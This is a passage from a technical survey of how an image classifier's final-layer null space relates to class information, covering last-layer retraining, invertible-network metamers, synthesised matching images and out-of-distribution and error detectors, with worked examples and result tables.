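The result depends on the classes and the network. With the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar things, the features separated buses from bicycles but mixed bicycles with motorcycles. Classes grouped at random separated much better. Yang and colleagues saw the finer structure in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG, an older design. Its strength also varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

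They probed whole feature vectors, so the difference between airplanes and dogs doesn't have to lie in the null space. It could, since a five-class head on a ResNet-18 has at least 507 null dimensions out of 512. But the network might give dogs slightly higher logits than airplanes for their shared class, and then the difference would be partly in the row space.

They also proved a related result for a simplified network trained on four clusters of points with two labels. After training, its hidden layer represents clusters with the same label differently. The output is the sum of the hidden units, so all but one of the hidden dimensions are null. The theorem covers the total distance between clusters, but not how much of that distance is in the null space.

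### Features that a retrained head can use

Experiments on misleading backgrounds provide further evidence that a head can leave useful class information unused. The Waterbirds dataset shows waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a network can do well by relying on the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, froze such a network and trained a new head on held-out images in which every combination was equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few blond people are men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

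These experiments also used whole features, but they are more relevant to the null space because they had few classes. The row space of a two-class head has at most two dimensions, so a new head restricted to it could use at most two numbers per image and would sometimes differ from the original head only in its threshold.

Suppose the features are (bird, background), each +1 for water and −1 for land, and the head has rows (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5). The first logit minus the second is bird + 3 × background, and the null space is spanned by (3, −1).

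| Image | Features | Logit difference | Product with (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | −2 | 4 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | 2 | −4 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |

The head classifies the waterbird on land as a landbird and the landbird on water as a waterbird. No threshold can correct both errors, because the waterbird on land scores lower than the landbird on water. The null component contains enough information to identify the bird in all four images. A new head that read only the first feature would have 90% of its squared weight in the old head's null space.

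Something similar probably happens in the real networks, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not test it. To do so, one could train another new head on only the two old logits. If its accuracy on the worst combination were well below 92.9%, the rest of the improvement would have come from the old head's null component, which would then contain class information that the logits lack.

The head in the example has not settled. On every image, its error and the null component point towards the same class, so further training would give the bird more weight. Once a head has settled, its training images can't correct it further in this way, but it can still make mistakes on new images from rare groups. In line with this, Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the head worked much better with held-out images than with the original training set.

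Their most extreme test used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. During training, the digit always agreed with the correct label. The network relied completely on the digit and got every image wrong in the worst group, where the halves disagreed. A probe trained on balanced data could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. The probe was less accurate when the bottom half showed a photograph of a car or truck, so features that a head doesn't use can't always be recovered.

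Hill and colleagues later narrowed down why retraining helps. A new head did no better than the original when the held-out images had the same balance of groups as the training set, but did much better when the groups were more evenly balanced. So the original head's weights seem to suit the mix of images it was trained on, and the neglected features become more useful when that mix changes.

Retraining can also change a classifier with many classes. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head for an ImageNet ResNet-50 on images with altered textures. When shape and texture indicated different classes, the share of decisions that matched the shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. The old head's row space had up to 1,000 dimensions, so the new head may have used shape information from that space and not from the null component.

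## Images that share a classifier's output but differ in content

Null removal, swaps and probes all work on feature vectors. Some edited vectors may not correspond to any image, so an edit that preserves the logits doesn't prove that two images with different content can have the same logits.

### Features that no image can produce

In ResNet-50, each penultimate feature is the average of one channel's ReLU outputs over a grid of positions, so it cannot be negative. But removing the null-space component of a feature vector can create negative entries.

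Suppose a head has rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Its null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), so null removal subtracts the average of the three features from each one. An image with features (4, 1, 1) has logits (3, 0). Null removal turns the features into (2, −1, −1), which gives the same logits, but no image can produce these features because two of them are negative. Subtracting only 1 from each feature gives (3, 0, 0), which has no negative entries, but there may still be no image with exactly these features.

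Null removal leaves a vector perpendicular to the null space. If the null space contains a vector with only positive entries, such as (1, 1, 1), the result must have a negative entry unless it is zero. By Wendel's theorem, a random 1,048-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space contains such a vector with probability about 86%. A trained head's null space isn't random, but a linear program could check whether a particular head's null space contains one.

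Swaps can cause the same problem. If a second image has features (1, 0, 0.5), its null component is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Replacing the first image's null component with this one produces (2.5, −0.5, −0.5), even though both parts come from real images.

Vision transformers usually apply layer normalisation before the head. It gives the entries of each vector a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Ignoring the learned scale and offset, (1, 1, −1, −1) is a possible output. If the head ignores only the fourth entry, null removal gives (1, 1, −1, 0), which is not a possible output because its mean is 0.25 and its variance is 0.69. The fourth entry must be −1 for the mean to be 0, so no other possible output has the same logits, even though the head has a null space. With 24 null dimensions, the constraints on mean and variance would typically leave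 22 dimensions in which the features could vary without changing the logits.

### Swapping null components in an invertible network

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using a network that can run backwards. The network turns an image into a vector with as many numbers as the image has, and every such vector maps back to exactly one array of pixels.

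Invertible layers make this possible. One type splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs a and b + h(a), where h can be any function, including a neural network. If a = 2, b = 5 and h squares its input, the output is (2, 9). Computing h(2) = 4 again and subtracting it from 9 reverses the layer and recovers b = 5.

The first c outputs of the whole network serve as the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest, which Jacobsen and colleagues call nuisance variables. In the terms used here, W consists of an identity matrix followed by zeros, and the nuisance variables are the null component. They take the logits of one image and the nuisance variables of another, then run the network backwards:

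x′ = F⁻¹(logits of image i, nuisance variables of image j)

This is the swap test from the section on null removal, except that it produces an image. Such images are called metamers, a term from vision science for physically different stimuli that produce the same response.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained these networks on MNIST and ImageNet. The ImageNet network had an error rate of 29.5%, between ResNet-18's 30.4% and ResNet-50's 24.7%. In their examples, each new image looks like the one that supplied its nuisance variables but has exactly the logits of another image, which can be from a different class. The ImageNet images sometimes contain coloured artefacts. Jacobsen and colleagues also note that the method would sample from the true image distribution only if logits and nuisance variables were independent.

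A small non-linear network trained on MNIST to predict the digit from the nuisance variables had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the logits. The classifier's null component therefore contains almost complete class information. Much of this information must also be in the logits, because they identify nearly every digit on their own.

The result doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary classifier's head. An invertible network cannot discard anything before its last step, so its nuisance variables contain everything that an ordinary network would lose in any layer. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the nuisance variables would make up 149,528 of 150,528 numbers, so it is not surprising that they determine most of what the image looks like.

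### A loss that penalises class information in the null component

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to cross-entropy, which rewards class information in the logits but doesn't penalise it elsewhere. They use mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With y for the label, x for the image, zₛ for the logits and zₙ for the nuisance variables, the information divides in two ways:

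I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ) = I(y; zₙ) + I(y; zₛ | zₙ)

Ordinary training raises I(y; zₛ). To lower I(y; zₙ) as well, they add a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the nuisance variables. For an image of class k, let pₖ be the probability that the logits give the correct class and qₖ the probability from the second classifier. The new loss is

−log pₖ + log qₖ

The main network minimises this loss, while the second classifier maximises it. A further term encourages the nuisance variables to follow independent normal distributions.

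They tested the change on MNIST and on two altered versions. In one, the position of an extra pixel gave away the digit during training, and the pixel was absent at test time. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture during training but a random one at test time. The error rates for the invertible network were:

| Test | Cross-entropy | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from the logits | 0.39% | 0.38% |
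| MNIST, from the nuisance variables | 0.34% | 27.70% |
| Extra pixel absent | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| Background textures random | 73.71% | 59.99% |

With the new loss, swapping nuisance variables changed the style of a digit but no longer turned it into another digit. Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of up to 38 percentage points over an ordinary ResNet on the altered datasets. When both networks have the same architecture, the improvements are 22 and 14 points.

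The paper describes the class information as mostly removed from the nuisance variables, but the second classifier is still right 72.3% of the time (an error of 27.7%), when guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The paper's theorem says that the logits keep all the class information when the data change in certain ways, but it assumes that the nuisance variables contain none. The experiments therefore don't meet the theorem's conditions, though they do support the method.

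To show that ordinary networks have a similar weakness, they changed images by gradient descent until a ResNet-152 gave them nearly the same logits as a chosen image from another class. They used 3,000 steps per image and set no limit on how much the pixels could change. The images kept their original content. The experiment did not establish whether the feature vectors also matched, so it is unclear whether the differences in content lay in the head's null space or were lost in earlier layers.

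Such a pair also has two interpretations. If a picture of a dog has the logits of a cat picture, the classifier has failed to respond to the difference between dog and cat. But if the optimiser made the picture by adding faint patterns to a dog picture with ordinary dog logits, the classifier has also responded too strongly to those patterns. Jacobsen and colleagues regard these as complementary descriptions of the same failure.

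### What the logits still contain

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, found that a classifier's logits reveal much more about an image than its class. The logits would reveal little else if training sent class information to the row space and everything else to the null space. They trained an image generator to reconstruct 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures from the logits. A second network, trained at the same time, scored each picture on whether it looked real and fitted the logits.

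Teterwak and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-152 with a robust one, which had also trained on images with small changes designed to cause errors. Reconstructions from both networks preserved colour, texture and the general background, but often not left–right orientation, exact positions, background details or the number of objects. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images with the originals and judged the robust network's version closer 76.5% of the time. Reconstructions of misclassified images were also faithful, so the researchers conclude that the errors come from badly placed decision boundaries and not from a faulty representation of the image.

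The generator also receives random numbers, so it can produce several pictures from the same logits. These pictures mostly differed in pose, size, position and small details of shape, and some were mirror images. The logits may leave out these properties, or the generator may have failed to use information they contained.

Teterwak and colleagues then changed the logits and kept the random numbers fixed:

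| Change to the logits | Robust ResNet-152 | Standard ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant to all | Mainly contrast and sharpness, with subtle changes in shape | Some colour changes, and loss of content after large negative shifts |
| Multiply all by about 0.5 to 2 | Almost only contrast and sharpness | Slight changes in content |
| Add separate random noise to each | Some change in content, but the source remained recognisable | Much larger changes in content |

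The first row shows that a direction can contain visual information without affecting the probabilities. Teterwak and colleagues confirmed this without the generator by brightening images and measuring the change in the logits. The best-fitting shift increased with brightness for the robust network, and the pattern was weaker for the standard network. This information concerns the image's appearance, so it isn't evidence that ignored directions contain class information.

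A reconstruction often gets a different label from its original. When the original was classified correctly, the robust network gave the reconstruction the same label only 54% of the time, and the standard network only 49.3%. So although the reconstructions reveal a lot about what the logits contain, they can't be used to identify images that share the same logits.

### Images matched at a chosen layer

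Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, synthesised images that produce nearly the same activations as a photograph at any chosen layer. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 24,000 steps to match the photograph's activations. They kept an image only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's more closely than those of random image pairs matched each other.

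The experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. Participants saw either a photograph or a synthesised image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of the 16 categories. The first experiment had 22 participants and five standard networks, and the second had 21 participants and five networks trained on larger datasets.

People recognised about 89% or more of the photographs. For the synthesised images, recognition fell as the matched layer got later, to near chance (6.25%) for the latest layers. The networks still recognised these images. Adversarial training, the method behind the robust ResNet-152, made the images easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as photographs. Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer images from a standard ResNet-50, which suggests that many of the changes a network is invariant to are specific to that network.

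Because these networks process an image layer by layer, images that match at one layer also match at all later ones. If two images match at the penultimate features, their null components are also the same, so the head's null space cannot explain any difference between them. People's recognition was already falling for images matched at earlier layers, so part of the loss must come from those layers. The difference in recognition between images matched at the penultimate features and images matched only at the logits would better measure the head's contribution.

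Even that comparison would have a weakness here, because many late-layer images look like noise. When people no longer recognise anything in either set, their answers cannot be used to detect an additional loss in the head. The search also finds only some of the matching images. Adding a preference for smooth images made the ones it found somewhat easier to recognise, so the choice of search method affects the result.

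### Keeping one logit while changing the image

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses a different search, called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It looks for images that are as far as possible from a reference image at one layer but produce nearly the same response in a chosen unit at a later layer. A generator turns 4,096 numbers into an image, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies those numbers and keeps the ones whose images best meet both goals.

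The main experiments used a single ResNet-50 logit, such as the one for "cup", as the chosen unit. Maximising the distance between pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer changed texture and colour, while doing so in a late convolutional layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Tausani and colleagues also asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. Images from a robust ResNet-50 were easier to recognise than those from a standard one, but the gap narrowed at later layers. Recognition fell at later layers for the robust network but was highest at the late layer for the standard one. This differs from the results of Feather and colleagues, partly because they searched for images that match the reference at the chosen layer, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze moves away from the reference there.

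The images are weaker evidence about the full head, because the other 999 logits can change. A head with one row is insensitive to at least 2,047 of the 2,048 feature dimensions, including many that affect the other classes. The chosen logit also changed, falling by 34% on average when the search maximised pixel distance in the robust network. But the reference images were synthesised to produce an extreme response, and most of the altered images still activated the unit about as strongly as the top 0.1% of natural images.

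The method could search for different null components if it were changed to maximise the distance between penultimate features while keeping all the logits fixed. Any difference between the features would then lie in the null space. People could also guide the search directly, since *MAME* (Multidimensional Adaptive Metamer Exploration) already uses human perceptual feedback to look for metamers.

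### Losses in the head and losses in earlier layers

Let g(x) be the penultimate features of image x. If two images x and x′ have the same logits, the difference g(x′) − g(x) lies in the final layer's null space. If this difference is zero, earlier layers have already discarded whatever distinguishes the images. If it is nonzero, the final layer discards it, but earlier layers may also have discarded other differences between the images.

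Average pooling discards information before the final layer. If one channel has the values 4 and 0 at two positions, its average is 2. Swapping the values, or replacing both with 2, gives the same average. Two images could therefore have an object in different places and still have identical penultimate features. ReLU also discards information, since it turns both −1 and −5 into zero.

For a 224 × 224 image, pooling in ResNet-50 removes about 99% of the dimensions lost between the last feature map and the logits. The map has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers. Averaging over the positions leaves 2,048 numbers and removes 98,304 dimensions, while the head removes at least another 1,048. These counts don't measure how much class information each part contains, but a pair of images with the same logits is weak evidence about the head because pooling may have removed the differences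 between them.

**Separating the two sources.** One could synthesise images for three kinds of target, starting from the same pictures and using the same search:

| Target | Row-space part | Null component |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | Image i | Image i |
| Swap within a class | Image i | Another image of the same class |
| Swap between classes | Image i | An image of a different class |

If the null component comes from image j, the search minimises

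‖g(x) − (Πₚfᵢ + Πₙfⱼ)‖² = ‖Πₚ(g(x) − fᵢ)‖² + ‖Πₙ(g(x) − fⱼ)‖²

The first term on the right measures the mismatch in the part that determines the logits, and the second measures the mismatch in the null component. If the search can make the first term small but not the second, it has not found an image with the desired combination. Such an image may not exist, or the search may have got stuck.

The full matches show how much content can vary because of earlier layers alone. If images from swaps between classes resemble the class of image j more often than images from the other two groups do, the head's null space also contributes to the change in class content. People or CLIP could judge the images, and CLIP could process them directly, without a translator.

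The starting pictures matter because a search on a standard network may reach the target with changes too faint to see. All three groups would then still look like the starting pictures, even if their null components differed. Using a generator that produces only natural-looking images would make such faint changes less likely, though it might also exclude some valid images. Repeating the test on a robust network would also help.

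Using pairs of real photographs would avoid the question of whether an image with the chosen features exists. One could search a large collection for pairs with nearly the same logits but very different null components, then test whether people see more difference in class within these pairs than within pairs with similar null components. Close matches on 1,000 logits may be rare, so a head with ten classes would make the search easier. The comparison should also include the row-space components themselves, because a large difference in them can change the logits very little when some singular values are small.

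## Null components of unfamiliar and misclassified images

Researchers can also study null components without editing any features, by passing ordinary images through a trained classifier and comparing the null components of familiar images with those of unfamiliar or misclassified ones. Every feature vector then comes from a real image, whereas an edited vector may be one that no image can produce. But researchers don't control how the groups of images differ. Photographs of an unknown class may also have unusual lighting, texture or contrast, any of which could change the null component.

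Most of the evidence comes from OOD detection, which aims to recognise inputs unlike the training data. A detector gives each image a score that should be higher for familiar images. Researchers usually report two figures:

- AUC, the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%.
- The false positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of the familiar ones. Guessing gives 95%.

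In the three-feature example, an unfamiliar image with features (2, 1, 20) has the same logits as the class A image (2, 1, 3), so any score based only on the logits is the same for both. The null component distinguishes them, because it is 20 for the unfamiliar image and only 3 or −3 for the training images.

### Why a detector needs no class information

Cook and colleagues built an early detector of this kind, NuSA (Null Space Analysis), to catch images of unknown classes, such as a picture of a dog shown to a network that tells cat species apart. NuSA treats an input as a likely outlier if the input's null component is long, and it can use the null spaces of weight matrices throughout the network.

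Null components can help detect unfamiliar images even if they don't encode classes. Under full collapse, all training images have the same null component, so it carries no class information. This makes detection easier, because any image with a different null component must be unlike the training images. *Quantifying Overfitting* (2023) describes an older method by Bodesheim and colleagues that deliberately creates a similar situation by mapping training samples to a single point.

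Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, proposed that collapse also affects the features of unfamiliar inputs, and based a detector on the resulting geometry. *Quantifying Overfitting* uses properties of the null space to estimate how far a network has overfitted its training data. Neither method requires the null component to contain class information.

### New domains and the span of the training features

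A familiar class can also appear in an unfamiliar form, such as a sketch shown to a network trained on photographs. Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't forget the nullspace!* that classifiers sometimes fail on such images because the images' features lie in a null space, which they call null-space occupancy. They found this failure in multiple networks across five datasets: RotatedMNIST (rotated digits), PACS and DomainNet (objects in several visual styles), TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras in different places) and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet classes).

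Their null space belongs to "features learnt from source data", not to the head's weights. It consists of directions that the training features do not occupy. The two are related, though. For a settled head with weight decay, the equation derived in the section on training theory gives, for any direction v,

λWv = average of (y − p)(fᵀv)

If the training features never vary along v, then fᵀv is constant and can be factored out of the average. If the bias has no weight decay, the average of y − p is zero, so Wv = 0 and the head ignores v. The head can also ignore directions in which the training features do vary, as the three-feature example showed.

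Suppose photographs of cats have features (2, 0) and photographs of dogs have (−2, 0). A settled head uses only the first feature, so the second is the null component. A sketch of a dog has features (0.3, −1.5), and the head classifies it as a cat because the first feature is positive. One simple measure of occupancy is the null component's share of the feature vector's squared length, which is 0% for the photographs and 96% for the sketch.

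This figure doesn't show what the second feature means. If sketches of cats have a value of +1.5 for that feature, the null component identifies the class and the head fails to use this information, whereas if all sketches have −1.5, the null component identifies only the style. Occupancy and accuracy are the same in both cases.

With more than a million training images and 2,048 features, the training features usually vary in every direction and so have no exact null space. Researchers therefore have to choose which directions count as occupied. Idnani and colleagues compared several choices and got consistent improvements on new domains by projecting intermediate features onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy. *Quantifying Overfitting* instead describes the remedy as a training method, orthogonal gradient descent, that changes the weights to reduce occupancy.

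Removing a component that lies in the next layer's exact null space cannot change any prediction, so the projection's success means that at least some of what it removed affected the later layers, even though these directions were of little use on the training images. The result is therefore more about unhelpful variation within the network than about class information that the head discards.

Idnani and colleagues report similar null-space behaviour in networks trained on poisoned data, which someone has altered to make the network malfunction.

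### Two scores from one feature vector

ActSub, the detector by Zöngür and colleagues, uses the equal-length split mentioned earlier. They call the directions with the largest singular values decisive and the rest insignificant. For ResNet-50, the insignificant subspace contains the whole null space plus the row-space directions that the head weights least.

ActSub computes a separate score from each part:

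- For the insignificant part, it finds the most similar training images in a random 10% of the training set and averages their cosine similarity s̄ with the new image. The score is −log(1 − s̄), which spreads out values close to 1.
- For the decisive part, it first applies a method called SCALE, which enlarges features by an amount that depends on their largest entries. It then computes logits ℓₖ and takes log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ), which is high when at least one logit is high.

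The final score multiplies the two, after raising the first to a power that the researchers tune for each network.

The split matters for SCALE because two equivalent vectors can have different largest entries. In the pair (4, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0) from the previous section, the largest entry is 67% of the total in the first vector and 100% in the second, so a method that uses large entries treats the two vectors differently.

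### Ignored directions and distant images

A fair comparison of the subspaces requires the same kind of score for each. Zöngür and colleagues used cosine similarity for each subspace of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their near images come from two collections of unknown classes that resemble ImageNet's. Their far images come from iNaturalist (species of plants and animals), Textures (patterned surfaces) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

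| Part of the features | Near: AUC | Near: false positives | Far: AUC | Far: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 70.2% | 73.7% | 76.3% | 60.5% |
| All features | 71.8% | 70.1% | 87.8% | 40.8% |
| Insignificant | 67.5% | 76.3% | 92.7% | 29.3% |
| Exact null component | 66.4% | 77.6% | 92.2% | 31.1% |

The ignored directions work much better for far images, while the decisive ones work slightly better for near images. The exact null component does almost as well as the larger insignificant subspace, so most of that subspace's advantage on far images doesn't depend on directions that weakly affect the logits.

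The near images are more relevant to class encoding because they show unknown classes in fairly familiar kinds of photograph. On these images, the exact null component does only 16 percentage points better than guessing. The comparison also does not include a random subspace of the same size, so it cannot show whether training made null components better or worse at this task.

A more detailed breakdown suggests that much of the signal comes from how surfaces look. The table shows false positive rates for two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2, on four collections of unfamiliar images. SUN and Places contain scenes.

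| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-50, insignificant | ResNet-50, decisive | MobileNetV2, insignificant | MobileNetV2, decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 8.5% | 43.5% | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| iNaturalist | 42.8% | 6.7% | 82.7% | 12.5% |
| SUN | 56.7% | 15.2% | 83.5% | 17.3% |
| Places | 69.2% | 22.0% | 91.9% | 28.7% |

The insignificant score beats the decisive one only on Textures. For MobileNetV2, the insignificant score is close to chance on the other three collections, even though they also contain unfamiliar subjects. If the ignored directions mainly encoded what an image shows, it would be odd for their score to work on patterned surfaces but not on scenes and species. Because the two scores use different formulas, comparing one score across collections is safer than comparing the two scores with each other, but both comparisons support the same conclusion.

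Another experiment by Zöngür and colleagues supports this reading. They removed the 512 highest-variance directions and got an AUC of 71.6% on far images with the residual. When they forced the residual to include the softmax-invariant direction, the AUC rose to 90.6%. Moving along this direction raises all logits equally, which Teterwak and colleagues linked mainly to contrast and sharpness, at least in a robust network. The exact null space does not contain this direction, however, so its AUC of 92.2% must come from something else.

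Removing the exact null space explains little of the improvement on near images. With SCALE applied to the full features, the false positive rate on near images is 59.8%. Removing the exact null component first gives 59.7%, while removing the whole insignificant part gives 56.4%. The gain therefore comes from dropping row-space directions with small singular values. Dropping them also raises the decisive score's false positive rate on far images from 17.8% to 29.3%. Combining both scores lowers the rates to 52.6% for near images and 14.3% for far ones, compared with 59.8% and 16.5% for SCALE alone.

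In their supplement, Zöngür and colleagues report that they counted the artistic images in ImageNet-R as familiar when tuning the decisive score, so that it would respond to meaning rather than style. The difference in what the two scores respond to is thus partly a design choice. They also found that classification accuracy stops improving once the decisive part is about as long as the insignificant part. This shows that the insignificant part adds little to the original head's accuracy, but a probe might still recover the class from it.

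The method also improves detection for ViT-B/16, whose 1,000-class head normally has no null space. Combined with GEN, another scoring method, it lowers the false positive rate on near images from 70.8% to 64.1%. Separating weakly weighted directions can therefore help even when the head has no null space.

### Identical energy scores

Many detectors use only the logits, for instance through the free energy:

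F(x) = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

Familiar images should have low free energy. But Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues point out in *FEVER-OOD* that a familiar and an unfamiliar image have identical free energies if their features differ only by a null-space vector. In the three-feature example, (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 20) both have a free energy of −2.31. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the free energy but not the probabilities, so moving from (2, 1, 3) to (7, 6, 3) lowers the free energy to −7.31.

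Directions with small singular values cause a milder version of the problem. Isaac-Medina and colleagues therefore tried adding a training penalty proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value, and inserting an extra linear layer before the final layer to reduce the number of features.

The tests of these changes used three methods, VOS, FFS and Dream-OOD, which generate artificial outliers for training. The table gives average false positive rates. Some results with the extra layer also use the singular-value penalty.

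| Training images and method | Original features | No changes | Best width of extra layer | Width equal to number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VOS | 128 | 33.7% | 28.2% (96) | 37.6% (10) |
| CIFAR-10, FFS | 128 | 34.8% | 30.8% (32) | 35.8% (10) |
| CIFAR-100, VOS | 128 | 71.0% | 68.6% (114) | 68.7% (100) |
| CIFAR-100, FFS | 128 | 71.9% | 66.1% (114) | 67.5% (100) |
| CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD | 512 | 51.0% | 42.8% (100) | 42.8% (100) |
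| ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD | 512 | 39.3% | 36.5% (100) | 36.5% (100) |

ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. At a width of 100, the final layer is square and normally has no null space. Isaac-Medina and colleagues say that this width effectively eliminates the null space.

The original features still have a null space after the extra layer is added. Let G be the matrix of the extra layer and W′ that of the new final layer. The logits are W′Gf plus a constant, where f is the vector of original features, and W′G has at most 100 independent rows. With 512 original features, at least 412 dimensions therefore have no effect on the logits, as before. Two images whose original features differ only in these dimensions still have identical free energies. The extra layer now does some of the discarding that the final layer did before.

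The improvements need another explanation. The extra layer changes how the whole network trains, and VOS and FFS create artificial outliers in feature space, so they may work better with fewer dimensions. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that ten dimensions are too few for these methods, which would explain their poor results on CIFAR-10 at that width. The singular-value penalty also has mixed effects on its own. With Dream-OOD, it lowered the false positive rate to 44.3% on CIFAR-100 but raised it to about 65% on ImageNet-100, where the final layer was already pretrained.

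The proof of identical scores is sound, but it is about feature vectors. The experiments compare detection rates and don't identify pairs of real images whose feature vectors differ only in the null space. Even if such pairs exist, the null-space difference could reflect class, style or something else.

### Confident errors

Misclassified images bear more directly on class encoding than unfamiliar images do, because their correct labels are known and are among the head's own classes. Shin and Kim studied whether features can reveal errors that softmax confidence misses. Their method, CANARY, removes the 512 highest-variance directions from an image's features and keeps the residual. It then measures the distance from this residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images that the network correctly assigned to the predicted class.

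To combine this distance with the largest softmax probability, CANARY converts each to a number between 0 and 1 by ranking it among correctly classified validation images. With sₘ for confidence and sᵣ for the residual, the combined score is

S = w ln sₘ + (1 − w) ln sᵣ

The weight w comes from ordinary validation images. It ranges from 0.95 for networks with good confidence scores to 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, so confidence always gets most of the weight.

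Shin and Kim tested the score on ImageNet images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels each, on difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A), and on ImageNet-R. The next table shows the chance that a correct prediction gets a higher score than a wrong one, averaged over these 77 conditions.

| Network | Confidence alone | Confidence and residual | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37% | 85.45% | 0.08 |
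| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31% | 85.76% | 0.45 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18% | 84.06% | 0.88 |

The gains are small but consistent. The combined score did at least as well as confidence alone in 379 of 385 conditions across five networks, and its largest loss was 0.02 percentage points. Weaker confidence scores left more room for improvement. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning, the one with the weaker confidence score gained 0.42 points and the other gained 0.08.

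Shin and Kim compared each image with its predicted class instead of with all training images. On ViT-B/16, this improved the ranking by 5.6 points when they used the residual alone, so residuals differ between classes. The gain shrank to about 0.2 points on every network once they added softmax confidence. Most of the class information in the residual that helps to find errors is therefore redundant with the network's confidence.

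Residuals seem to add a little information beyond confidence. On ImageNet-A, comparing residuals with those of the predicted class still helped for every network when confidence was included. Comparing them with those of all training images helped less and made the ViT-B/16 score worse. Classes with more varied residuals also had higher error rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64.

These findings apply to low-variance directions, not to the head's null space. In ViT-B/16, that null space normally contains only the zero vector, because the logits determine the features, including the residual. The improvement for ViT-B/16 therefore shows only that the full set of logits contains information missing from the largest probability. A better test would use ResNet-50, with the exact null component in place of the residual.

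Shin and Kim note that CANARY also misses confident errors when both the residual and the head's output look typical of the wrong class. On two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, the residual alone did little better than guessing, at 55% to 57%, compared with about 75% on features from vision transformers.

### Class, style or length

The length of a feature vector is the easiest alternative explanation to check. Doubling (2, 1, 3) to (4, 2, 6) doubles the null component, so the score of a detector that measures the null component's length would change even though the vector's direction is the same. Cosine similarity would not change. ActSub's results for the exact null component use cosine similarity, so length alone cannot explain them.

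The length of the feature vector also complicates the link between occupancy and accuracy. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs move further from the training data. A linear head would behave this way if the row-space part of the features shrank, because the logits Wf + b would then approach b. The row-space part can shrink because the features turn towards the null space or because the whole vector gets shorter. Measuring the null component's share of the squared length distinguishes these cases.

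For misclassified images, Shin and Kim compared two versions of an existing method that supplements softmax confidence with either the total size of the features or the length of a residual. The residual version did better on all five main networks. But the total-size version did slightly better than CANARY on DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, so using the residual isn't always better.

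Style is harder to rule out. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that training on a single kind of image, such as medical scans, suppresses directions outside the subspace that separates the classes, and that these directions help reveal a new domain. Across eight datasets, its additional training loss, which restores sensitivity to these directions, lowered false positive rates on images from other domains by more than ten percentage points for several distance-based detectors, without reducing classification accuracy. This result favours style over class as an explanation of successful detection, although the class subspace need not match the head's row space.

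*Position*, a critique of OOD detectors built on supervised classifiers, argues more generally that feature-based methods are wrong to treat a large distance in feature space as evidence that an image is out of distribution. An unusual photograph of a known class may lie far from the training images, and an image of an unknown class may lie close to them. A large change in the null component is therefore not a reliable sign of a change in class.

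Comparing ordinary photographs and artistic renditions of both known and unknown classes could separate the effect of class from that of style. If null components mostly reflect style, they should distinguish photographs from renditions of the same classes better than they distinguish known from unknown classes in ordinary photographs. It would help to match the four groups for contrast and texture and to run the same comparison on random subspaces of equal size.

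A more direct test compares correctly classified and misclassified images from the test set. In all of these images, the two highest logits belong to classes A and B, the gap between those logits is similar across images, and the correct label is A or B. If the null components predict which label is correct, even after controlling for the remaining logits, they contain class information that the head could have used but did not. If they only reflect which class the head predicted, they won't help distinguish its correct predictions from its errors.

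## Language models and ignored directions that still have effects

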